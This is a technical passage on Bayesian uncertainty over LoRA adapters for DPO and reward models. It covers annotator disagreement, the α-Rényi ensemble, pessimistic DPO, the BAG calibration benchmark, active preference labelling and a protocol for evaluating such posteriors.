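The most useful pairs have a predicted preference near 50 per cent and a highly uncertain gap. According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), Kveton and colleagues adapted D-optimal design to DPO in 2025, with worst-case guarantees on the error of the estimated logits.

### Generating text from the posterior

A change to the adapter that raises or lowers the log-probabilities of both responses equally leaves u unchanged, so the comparison contributes no curvature in that direction. Such an offset does not affect which response a reward model prefers, but a language model's probabilities must sum to one, so the offset moves probability to or from responses that nobody compared. If the reference gives two responses a probability of 0.3 each, a sampled adapter can reduce both to 0.1 and still predict a 50 per cent preference, while the probability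 of any other response rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

Good calibration on preferences is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities of the answers themselves are well calibrated. Ordinary DPO maximises the likelihood of preferences rather than outputs, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that this pushes the model towards overconfidence in its preferred answers.

There are three obvious ways to turn a set of sampled adapters into text.

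The developer can draw one adapter from the posterior and use it for the whole response. This samples exactly from the posterior predictive distribution and takes no more computation than ordinary generation. In a conversation, the developer should keep the same adapter throughout, or the model may change its position between turns.

Averaging token probabilities means computing the next-token distribution under every adapter at each step and sampling from the average. A simple average does not give the posterior predictive, because it ignores how probable the text so far was under each adapter. For example, adapter 1 might begin with a refusal 99 per cent of the time and adapter 2 only 1 per cent. Once a refusal has begun, adapter 1 continues it with probability 0.99 and adapter 2 with probability 0.5. The simple average is 0.745, so about a quarter of refusals turn into compliance midway.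 The correct calculation weights each adapter by the probability it gave to the text so far, which raises the chance of continuing to 0.985. With those weights, the method samples from the same distribution as using one adapter per response, but S adapters require S forward passes per token instead of one.

**Averaging weights** needs only one forward pass but discards the uncertainty. For a Gaussian posterior, the average adapter is the mean. In an ensemble, averaging the factors can also fail because different factors can give the same update. For example, (B, A) and (−B, −A) give the same update, but their factors average to zero. Averaging the products BA avoids this error, although the result can have a rank as high as S·r.

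Sampling one adapter per response is the best choice for most purposes, but it requires running the real network with sampled weights, because linearisation is impractical for a full next-token distribution. This makes the damage that Roy and colleagues found when they sampled from a Laplace posterior a serious concern. Variational training is safer in this respect because it fits the noise using the real network's losses. Those losses cover only comparisons, so a developer should also check how far each sampled adapter moves from the reference model on ordinary text.

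A small β can hide large differences between adapters. If one adapter makes a response 20 times as likely as the reference does and another makes it one-twentieth as likely, the implicit rewards at β = 0.1 are 0.3 and −0.3. Against a response with an implicit reward of zero, the adapters predict preferences of 57 and 43 per cent. These probabilities differ by only 14 percentage points, yet one adapter is 400 times as likely as the other to generate the response. Measuring disagreement only on preference probabilities would miss this difference.

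An older method measures the spread of the implicit reward without a posterior over the adapter. According to *RewardUQ*, Mehta and colleagues (2023) put a dropout layer just before the output layer of a DPO model, then took the mean and standard deviation of the implicit reward over several forward passes. This leaves out uncertainty in the earlier layers.

### When annotators disagree

The likelihood assumes that one adapter's preference probabilities apply to every annotator. If n annotators judge the same pair and split evenly, the posterior for the implicit reward gap centres on zero with a standard deviation of about 2/√n, or 0.02 for 10,000 labels. Almost all of the posterior then lies near a preference probability of 50 per cent. This is the right prediction for a randomly chosen annotator, but it doesn't show that each annotator may have a firm opinion.

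Disagreement can also produce preferences that no Bradley-Terry model fits. If three equally large groups rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and so predicts 50 per cent on every pair, for an average loss of 0.693, whereas the correct prediction of two thirds would give 0.637. Training an adapter for each group and averaging their predictions could achieve the lower loss.

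An ordinary posterior does not recover this mixture. It weights each adapter by how well it fits all the labels, and an adapter that matches one group's ranking contradicts 44 per cent of them. As the dataset grows, the posterior concentrates on the compromise.

### The α-Rényi ensemble

Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, train a set of LoRA adapters together so that different adapters can explain different data. If adapter i gives the annotator's choice a probability of rᵢ, the loss for one comparison is

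ℓ_α = −(1/α) log( (1/M) Σᵢ rᵢ^α )

for M adapters and α between 0 and 1. As α approaches 0, this becomes the average of the adapters' separate DPO losses. At α = 1 it is the loss of their averaged prediction, so a pair incurs little loss if enough of the adapters explain it well.

Each adapter's gradient is its ordinary DPO gradient multiplied by

wᵢ = rᵢ^α / Σⱼ rⱼ^α

These weights route each preference pair mainly to the adapters that already predict it, but the routing is fairly soft. If two adapters assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the observed choice, their weights at α = 0.8 are 0.85 and 0.15. The ordinary DPO gradient is proportional to 1 − rᵢ, so the weighted gradient still pushes the second adapter 1.6 times as strongly as the first, compared with nine times at α = 0. Routing is much sharper in supervised fine-tuning, where the adapters' log-likelihoods for a long response can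 differ by many nats.

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues illustrate the effect with three models and two observations. A generalist gives each observation a likelihood of 0.3. One specialist gives 0.9 to the first observation and 0.01 to the second, and the other specialist does the reverse. An ordinary posterior multiplies the likelihoods, so the generalist's 0.09 beats each specialist's 0.009. At α = 1 the comparison uses sums, and each specialist's 0.91 beats the generalist's 0.6. The specialists receive more probability when

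0.9^α + 0.01^α > 2 × 0.3^α

which happens once α exceeds about 0.56.

This example does not carry over directly to contradictory labels. If the two observations are opposite choices on the same pair, each model's likelihoods must sum to 1. A generalist then gives 0.5 to both, and specialists might give 0.9 and 0.1. The sums are equal at α = 1, and the generalist does better at every lower value. The three-group cycle favours a mixture only when α is above about 0.85. At α = 0.8, the value Cordero-Encinar and colleagues used in their experiments, equal rewards still minimise the expected loss. So the method may not separate groups of annotators even in a simple case where separating them would improve predictions.

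Cordero-Encinar and colleagues prove that if one adapter can represent the true probabilities, that adapter alone minimises the expected loss for every α up to 1. Any spread that remains with unlimited data therefore indicates that the model is misspecified. They call this spread epistemic uncertainty, but more comparisons of the same kind would not remove it. It could still help find conflicts in the data.

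The ensemble is also a poor measure of how scarce the data are. The full objective includes a KL divergence from the prior, which is infinite for a finite set of adapters. A practical version replaces it with weight decay, which drops the term that would keep the adapters different. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues acknowledge that diversity then depends mainly on the adapters' starting values. Their example code initialises the LoRA matrix B with random numbers instead of zeros, so the adapters disagree before training.

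### The refusal experiment

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues trained ten rank-4 adapters with DPO on each of three models, using β = 0.1. They tested the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusal. Each adapter generated 12 responses to every prompt, and a language model judged which were refusals. The table gives the mean refusal rate, then its variance across adapters.

| Model | Hard prompts, α = 0 | Hard prompts, α = 0.8 | Toxic prompts, α = 0 | Toxic prompts, α = 0.8 |
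|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.232 / 0.054 | 0.297 / 0.118 | 0.662 / 0.050 | 0.653 / 0.052 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.142 / 0.045 | 0.189 / 0.096 | 0.281 / 0.020 | 0.256 / 0.022 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.446 / 0.060 | 0.485 / 0.141 | 0.678 / 0.047 | 0.719 / 0.046 |

The variance at least doubled in every model on the hard prompts, which lie near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, but hardly changed on openly toxic prompts. Random variation from 12 responses would add at most about 0.02 to the variance. The higher mean refusal rates also explain little of the increase. A rate with mean m can have a variance of at most m(1 − m), and the observed variance rose from 24–37 per cent of that maximum to 56–63 per cent.

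The experiment shows that the method can concentrate disagreement between adapters on borderline prompts, but not that this disagreement predicts error. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues did not test whether the adapters disagreed more on prompts the model wrongly refused, or whether abstaining on high-variance prompts would improve the results. The mean refusal rate on hard prompts also rose in all three models, which is a worse result on a benchmark of excessive refusal.

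The training data also contained little conflict. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses, according to Barla and colleagues. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which removed the most ambiguous ones. A better test would use labels from identifiable groups of annotators and check whether the adapters recover those groups' opinions.

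### Uncertainty in the feedback

Several recent DPO variants adjust for uncertainty without putting a distribution on the weights. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) replaces the single noise scale of the Bradley-Terry model with one learned for each prompt, and sets margins by preference strength. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best version, which also normalises for length, won 68.0 and 65.3 per cent of comparisons with matched DPO models on two evaluation sets, as judged by a reward model.

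A learned noise scale would also be useful in a posterior, because labels on prompts with noisy feedback would narrow the posterior less. If the likelihood is σ(βu/s) for a prompt with noise scale s, the pair's curvature is multiplied by 1/s² at the same p.

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) weights pairs using signals about the faithfulness and reasoning structure of the answers, and reports better win rates and calibration than DPO on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A weighted loss is no longer the likelihood of the observed labels, so anyone building a posterior from it has to justify the weights as a measure of how much each label should count.

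*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "preference variance" to mean how much a model's predicted preferences vary across pairs of responses to one prompt. This variance can be high even for a single adapter with no uncertainty about its weights.

### Pessimistic DPO

Pessimistic methods reduce the probability of responses that the comparisons support poorly. Barla and colleagues do this with PEPO, which splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one LoRA adapter on each. They then combine the adapters by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to a response:

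π_out(y | x) ∝ min_ℓ π_ℓ(y | x)

The full method also centres each adapter's log-ratios for the prompt, to remove arbitrary offsets, and slightly shifts the sigmoid in the DPO loss.

How the adapters are combined greatly affects a response's probability. If one adapter makes a response 20 times more likely than under the reference model and another makes it 20 times less likely, averaging their probabilities gives about ten times the reference probability. Averaging is therefore optimistic, because a large increase from one adapter is enough to raise the result. Maximising the average implicit reward under the RLHF objective gives the geometric mean, which here equals the reference probability. Taking the minimum gives a twentieth of the reference probability. All three figures are before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

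The sum over all possible responses is too large to compute, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one adapter and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that adapter's own probability. The more the adapters disagree, the more responses it rejects. Barla and colleagues found that acceptance fell towards zero as training continued, and one evaluation on 805 prompts took about 80 hours on an A100 processor.

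The faster version takes the minimum probability across adapters at every token and rescales, which cut the evaluation to 1.25 hours. This is even more pessimistic than taking the minimum over whole answers. If two adapters give the tokens of a two-token answer probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), both give the whole answer 0.09, but the product of the token-level minimums is 0.01. Rejection sampling produced the best win rates, but the token-level version balanced quality and speed better.

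Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. Ordinary DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. The checkpoint with the lowest DPO validation loss did not have the best win rate, so early stopping on that loss did not solve the problem.

They also compared PEPO with two earlier pessimistic methods. χ²PO, from Huang and colleagues (2024), adds a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy. DPO+SFT, from Liu and colleagues (2024), adds a supervised loss on the responses in the dataset. At each method's best epoch, the win rates in per cent were:

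| Model | PEPO, token level | χ²PO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the best epoch was chosen on the same prompts used for the final score. Each figure also comes from one random seed.

A small experiment with three possible responses helps explain the difference. The dataset covered the best response well, but the reference policy almost never produced it. χ²PO treated that response as uncertain and chose a worse one, whereas PEPO chose the best one. When the dataset came from the reference policy, both methods did better than DPO. PEPO's advantage should therefore be greatest when the responses come from other models, as they do in UltraFeedback.

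The theory behind PEPO is less useful for language models than the experiments suggest. Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's performance depends on how well the data cover a good policy, not every possible policy. But the proof assumes a finite table of prompts and responses, and it needs at least 3.5 log(|X||A|²/δ) adapters, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, this is more than 7,000. The experiments used two to four adapters, and on two of the models adding more lowered the win rate because each adapter had fewer comparisons to learn from.

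*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) represents uncertainty in the rewards rather than the adapter weights, so it does not need a prior over those weights. It uses conformal prediction to build sets designed to contain the true value at a chosen rate, then optimises the policy pessimistically over those sets. Its performance bound separates the error due to the limits of the policy class from the errors due to calibration and finite data.

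PEPO's adapters are not posterior samples either. Each is trained on 1/L of the data, so in directions the data determine well, their variance is about L times what the full dataset would give. A developer could instead apply the minimum to adapters sampled from a DPO posterior. That posterior would use every comparison and include the prior uncertainty in directions the data don't determine. The developer would need to tune the number of samples as a penalty strength, because adding samples can lower the minimum but never raise it, even though it adds no evidence against the response.

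## Checking whether the uncertainty is worth its cost

A developer who has fitted a posterior needs to know whether it outperforms methods that take less computation. Samplawski and colleagues' Bayesian Adaptation Gym (BAG) is the broadest published comparison for LoRA posteriors. It tests question answering instead of preferences, so only some of its results carry over to reward models and DPO.

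### The benchmark's design

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL models, which also accept images, with 2 to 8 billion. They used rank-8 adapters and, in most experiments, 5,000 training steps of four examples each. The sampling methods averaged ten predictions, and every result is a mean over four random seeds. Each method kept the settings from its original code, so none was tuned for these models.

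Samplawski and colleagues criticise the datasets used in earlier work because they leave little room for fine-tuning to improve accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, ordinary LoRA raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent, so a posterior over the adapter describes a change that hardly matters. They therefore added tasks with more room for improvement. In SymbolicRegressionQA, the model sees a plotted curve and chooses which of four equations produced it, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.3 to 96.6 per cent. They also added SLAKE, which contains yes/no questions about medical scans, and MathVerse, which combines mathematics problems with diagrams.

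### Calibration against a single temperature

The table gives NLLs for the 8-billion-parameter models. The last three rows use the vision-language version.

| Dataset | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Ten-adapter ensemble | Laplace-LoRA | TFB | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.226 | 0.105 | 0.200 | 0.517 | 0.155 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.833 | 0.277 | 0.640 | 0.853 | 0.578 | 0.258 | 0.264 |
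| OpenBookQA | 0.350 | 0.221 | 0.285 | 0.245 | 0.268 | 0.217 | 0.210 |
| Winogrande, 160 examples | 3.030 | 0.636 | 2.540 | 0.652 | 2.060 | 0.722 | 0.803 |
| Winogrande, 640 | 2.614 | 0.583 | 1.803 | 0.605 | 1.867 | 0.613 | 0.648 |
| Winogrande, 2,558 | 1.415 | 0.516 | 0.738 | 0.466 | 0.993 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Winogrande, 10,234 | 0.362 | 0.369 | 0.358 | 0.338 | 0.361 | 0.356 | 0.390 |
| SLAKE | 0.980 | 0.270 | 0.716 | 0.320 | 0.582 | 0.276 | 0.265 |
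| MathVerse | 4.757 | 1.136 | 1.849 | 1.107 | 3.180 | 1.218 | 1.072 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling has the lowest NLL, or is within 0.02 of the lowest, in seven of the ten rows. It beats TFB in every row but one. The clearest gain from a posterior is on MathVerse, where ScalaBL raised accuracy from 51.3 to 58.4 per cent and lowered NLL. Temperature scaling cannot raise accuracy because it never changes which answer scores highest.

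Laplace-LoRA was the least consistent method. It had the lowest NLL on the largest Winogrande set but did worse than ordinary LoRA on both ARC sets. On ARC-Easy, as the text models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary LoRA's ECE fell from 16.8 to 1.7 per cent, while Laplace-LoRA's rose from 5.0 to 15.9, 31.7, 35.1 and 40.8 per cent. The largest model answered 97.2 per cent of the questions correctly, so nearly all of its calibration error was underconfidence. A likely cause is the loss of curvature in overconfident adapters, described earlier.

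### How much training data there is

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods help most when the training set is small, and that all the methods perform more alike as it grows. The Winogrande results support this when the Bayesian methods are compared with ordinary LoRA. BLoB reduced NLL from 3.030 to 0.722 with 160 examples, but made almost no difference with 10,234. On the largest set, ScalaBL was less accurate than ordinary LoRA, at 82.5 per cent against 85.9.

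Temperature scaling gave the lowest NLL on the two smallest training sets, and the variational methods overtook it only at 2,558 examples. But the comparison on small sets unfairly favours temperature scaling, because it used a validation set of 30,164 labelled questions. That is 189 times the size of the smallest training set, and anyone with so many labels would use most of them for training.

Temperature scaling needs far fewer examples. Fitting one number to n examples raises the expected NLL by about 1/(2n) over the best possible temperature, or 0.005 for 100 examples. Having validation examples that resemble the test examples matters more. On Winogrande with 640 training examples, temperature scaling still had an ECE of 12.6 per cent, compared with 10.8 for BLoB. A temperature fitted to 30,164 representative questions should do better, so the validation questions were probably easier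 than the test ones.

As in the original Laplace-LoRA experiments, the adapters trained for too long on the small sets, with 125 passes through the 160 examples. BAG's baselines include weight decay but not early stopping. Early stopping would probably have removed much of the overconfidence with no extra computation at prediction time.

### Unfamiliar subjects and noisy images

In BAG's experiments on text, temperature scaling mostly did better than the posteriors on unfamiliar questions, even though a temperature fitted to familiar questions applies the same correction everywhere. Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA and tested it on five subjects from a corrected version of MMLU. Temperature scaling had the lowest NLL on four of them. On physics its NLL was 0.965, compared with 1.692 for ordinary LoRA, 0.992 for Laplace-LoRA, 1.039 for ScalaBL and 1.215 for BLoB. A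 posterior did better only on biology, where the NLL was 0.304 for ScalaBL and 0.387 for temperature scaling.

The image test added Gaussian noise to the SLAKE scans, with a standard deviation of up to 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary LoRA remained confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less confident in theirs. Temperature scaling again performed about as well as these four methods.

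A developer needs the model to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Comparing the entropy of wrong and right answers at the same noise level is therefore more informative than measuring the entropy of wrong answers alone. A model that assigned 50 per cent to both answers on every yes/no question would have the highest possible entropy on its errors, but this would be useless for finding them because its right answers would have the same entropy.

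### Memory and latency

Samplawski and colleagues measured peak memory and time per prediction for text models of every size. The sampling methods ran their ten samples one after another, so they used no more memory than one ordinary adapter but were much slower than a single pass. None of them was significantly faster than the others.

Laplace-LoRA was slower than ordinary LoRA and used far more memory than any other method, and the gap widened as the model grew. Yang and colleagues had reported almost no extra memory, but they measured it while fitting the posterior, whereas BAG measured it during prediction. Laplace-LoRA needs gradients at prediction time, which probably explains most of the difference. A developer should therefore measure memory at the batch size the finished reward model will use.

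### Why calibration does not settle the preference case

For anyone who only needs calibrated probabilities, Samplawski and colleagues suggest collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature. But preference-tuned models are usually used to rank responses. Dividing every reward by the same positive number T leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n selects the same response at every temperature. In RLHF, dividing r by T has the same effect as multiplying β by T. When T is above 1, the policy stays closer to the reference but still favours the same responses. A separate variance for each response can change the ranking if the selection rule uses it.

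Suppose two pairs of responses both have a mean reward gap of 2, but the variance of the gap is 0.5 for the first pair and 8 for the second. Averaging over the posterior gives the higher-reward response about an 86 per cent chance of being preferred in the first pair and 73 per cent in the second. Temperature scaling uses only the mean gap, so it gives both pairs the same probability. If the posterior is right, annotators will disagree with the reward model about twice as often on the second pair.

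This suggests a direct test of the variances. Let m and v be the posterior mean and variance of the reward gap for a held-out comparison, and predict the preference with

P = σ( m / √(T² + c·v) )

With c = 0, the formula is temperature scaling. With T = 1 and c = π/8, it is the closed-form approximation to the posterior average. The developer fits T and c on one set of held-out comparisons, requiring c to be at least zero, and measures NLL on another. If NLL is no lower than with the best temperature alone, the variances do not improve the predictions. Because c rescales the variances, the result does not change if a badly chosen λ makes them all too large by the same factor.

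A simpler version is to group the held-out pairs by reward gap and check whether, within each group, high-variance pairs are wrong more often. Detecting a difference as large as 86 versus 73 per cent accuracy, at three standard errors, takes about 160 high-variance pairs and 160 low-variance pairs.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

A developer can test the uncertainty by using it to choose which pairs to label. The developer trains on a few comparisons, labels the pairs with the highest mutual information between the label and the adapter weights, retrains and repeats. A control run adds the same number of randomly chosen pairs each round. If both runs need the same number of labels to reach a given NLL, the uncertainty has not helped.

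The score used to select pairs for labelling matters because annotators often disagree. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that labellers typically agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons. Choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50 per cent needs no posterior, and rescaling the predictions with a temperature does not change the selection. But this method would use many labels on pairs that divide annotators anyway, which mutual information is meant to avoid.

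BAG includes a label-selection experiment on SymbolicRegressionQA. Samplawski and colleagues began with ten random labels, then repeatedly retrained the adapter from scratch, scored 1,000 random candidates and labelled the ten highest-scoring ones. The Bayesian methods scored candidates by mutual information, and the single-adapter methods scored them by the entropy of their predictions. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached lower NLLs than the single-adapter methods, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimated the curvature poorly from so few examples.

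The paper presents this as a stronger case for adapter posteriors than the calibration results, but the experiment does not isolate the value of the chosen labels. Each method both selects the labels and makes the test predictions, and BLoB or ScalaBL would probably have a lower NLL than ordinary LoRA even with identical labels. To separate the two effects, the same method would also have to be trained on labels for randomly chosen examples, and the paper describes no such run.

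### Evidence from preference data

Using mutual information to choose which preference pairs to label has had mixed results. On summaries of Reddit posts, Melo and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice, consistent with the earlier result in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They attribute part of the problem to choosing pairs in batches, because scoring each pair separately ignores the information gained from the other labels in the batch.

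In the earlier example, two equally probable adapters assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the same preference. One label provides 0.37 nats of information about which adapter is right. Labelling a second, equivalent pair adds only 0.15 nats, but a rule that scores pairs separately counts 0.37 for each. The Reddit dataset has 92,858 comparisons for selection but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so near-duplicates are common. In the batches chosen by mutual information, about 70 per cent of the prompts were distinct.

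Melo and colleagues add a term that favours prompts from sparsely sampled regions. Their method, BAL-PM, selects the pair with the highest value of

I + w · ( log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d )

Here I is the mutual information and w is a chosen weight. D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, measured in the language model's final-layer features. n(x) is the number of prompts already selected within a distance of D(x)/2 from x, d is the number of features, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The method updates n(x) after each selection, so choosing one prompt makes its neighbours less likely to be selected. It recomputes I only after labelling the whole batch and retraining.

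BAL-PM needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to reach the same likelihood on Reddit summaries, and 68 per cent fewer on news summaries, which it had not trained on. The saving on Reddit was 31 to 33 per cent with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. These figures exclude the 33,083 labelled comparisons that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. A project starting without labels would also have to pay for a validation set, although a much smaller one would be enough.

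The posterior in this experiment covers the weights of small neural networks that take the frozen language model's final features as input. Melo and colleagues call these networks an "ensemble of adapters", but the posterior doesn't cover LoRA weights or any other part of the language model. This saves a great deal of computation, because the language model processes each response once and every later round reuses the stored features. LoRA adapters change the features themselves, so the model has to process each response again for every adapter sampled from a LoRA posterior. Scoring 1,000 candidate pairs with ten sampled adapters takes 20,000 passes, or 2,000 for each label if the developer selects ten pairs. The developer has to repeat those passes after every round of training.

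Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of small ensemble to collect data efficiently in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. Their agents choose pairs of responses to get feedback on and train a reward model on that feedback. The best agent used double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward functions from the approximate posterior and picks the response that each one ranks highest. They report substantial benefits over agents that sampled responses passively or relied on a single reward estimate.

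*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) extends this approach by updating the reward model and the language model together as feedback arrives, and reports large savings in data. It uses an uncertainty-aware reward model, a rule for choosing informative comparisons, and a small positive addition to every reinforcement signal, so these savings do not measure the value of the uncertainty alone.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* shows that the most informative labels may not make the best training set. For each prompt, 30 language models write responses, an ensemble of small networks on a frozen model estimates each response's reward, and a selection rule chooses two responses for a language-model judge to compare. One rule selects the pair whose preference probability has the widest interval. Another, double reverse Thompson sampling, draws two reward functions and pairs the response ranked highest by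 one with the response ranked lowest by the other. This rule and a similar one, both of which favour large gaps in quality, produced better models than the alternatives, and the paper reports equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data.

Pairs with large predicted gaps provide little information about the reward. If the predicted preference is 98 per cent, the label can supply at most 0.10 nats, compared with 0.69 for an evenly matched pair. The benefit of training on these pairs probably comes from the contrast between the responses, which gives DPO a clear training example. Better downstream scores from such a dataset are therefore weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

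None of these studies uses a posterior over LoRA weights to select preference labels. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues train a distribution over adapters on preferences, but they tested it on refusals. Samplawski and colleagues describe BAG as the first use of Bayesian adapters to select labels, but their experiment used questions with known answers. No one appears to have tested whether an adapter posterior can reduce the number of preference labels needed.

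### A protocol for a preference-tuned model

The checks below are ordered from least to most work, so a developer can stop as soon as one of them rules the posterior out. They need data that the model has not trained on, split by prompt so that all responses to a prompt stay on the same side. The developer uses some of these data to fit temperatures and penalty strengths and keeps the rest for the final test. Labels used for fitting count towards each method's total, so with 8,000 comparisons, a method that needs 100 to fit a temperature trains on the other 7,900.

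An evaluation should compare the posterior with at least three baselines. Temperature scaling shows how much of the benefit comes from lowering confidence everywhere. A posterior over the last layer alone indicates whether uncertainty in the earlier layers adds anything. An ensemble of three to five adapters shows how well the same base model performs with a few more training runs.

A single larger reward model is also worth including, because ten passes through a small model take roughly as much computation as one pass through a model ten times the size. In *RewardUQ*, model size and the choice of starting model each affected results more than the uncertainty method did.

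On held-out pairs, the developer compares accuracy, NLL and ECE, then fits the formula with T and c to see whether the variances add information. Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, so the calibration test should include every pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does. *RewardUQ* also checks whether the upper and lower bounds on each preference probability are consistent with observed frequencies. All its methods had an error below 0.01, but bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would have an error of zero, so a low error is better evidence when the bounds are narrow.

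Shifted prompts should require judgements that the training comparisons do not cover, such as code review for a reward model trained on conversation. The developer measures how often a randomly chosen wrongly ranked pair has a higher variance of the reward gap than a randomly chosen correctly ranked pair. Uninformative variances give 50 per cent. The posterior also has to identify wrongly ranked pairs better than the simpler rule of distrusting the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, which any reward model can apply.

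**Gold-reward curves.** The developer draws up to a few hundred responses to each prompt, selects the best of n with and without the penalty, and scores the selected responses with a gold model built on a different base model. This is repeated for several values of n, which should include the one planned for use. With 1,000 prompts, if the difference between two methods' gold scores has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.03, so average differences below 0.06 are not reliable.

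The penalised curve should peak higher than the unpenalised one, because a developer who only wanted to avoid overoptimisation at large n could draw fewer responses. A further control shuffles the variances among the responses to each prompt. Shuffled penalties add noise to the ranking, which weakens the selection and can reduce overoptimisation without information about which rewards are uncertain. Penalties based on the real variances have to do better than the shuffled ones, and better than choosing the response with the lowest variance.

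If the posterior will guide labelling, the developer repeats the selection experiment with randomly chosen examples as a control, using the same method for the final predictions in both runs. If the posterior will be used to generate text from a DPO-trained model, the developer samples several adapters and compares how far each one diverges from the reference policy on ordinary prompts with how far the MAP adapter does. In either case, the results should include peak memory and time per response at the intended batch size.

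| Failure | What the tester sees |
|---|---|
| The posterior acts only as a temperature | NLL matches temperature scaling, and pairs with high variance are no more often wrong than others with the same reward gap |
| The posterior is too wide | Accuracy is high, but predicted preferences cluster near 50 per cent |
| The posterior is too narrow, or the sampled adapters have become alike | Accuracy falls on shifted prompts while mutual information stays close to zero |
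| The earlier layers add nothing | The last-layer posterior gives the same results on shifted prompts and gold-reward curves |
| All the adapters share an error | Gold reward falls as n grows, but the selected responses have low variances |
| The variance contains an arbitrary offset | Changing the prior on the reward head's bias changes which response wins |
| The penalty only favours typical responses | Choosing the lowest variance and ignoring the reward gives an equal or higher gold score |
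| The penalty is too strong | Gold reward is below the unpenalised score even at small n |
| Selected labels are redundant | Batches contain many near-duplicate prompts, and random choice does as well |
| Sampled DPO adapters damage the model | Some adapters produce incoherent text or diverge from the reference far more than the MAP adapter does |
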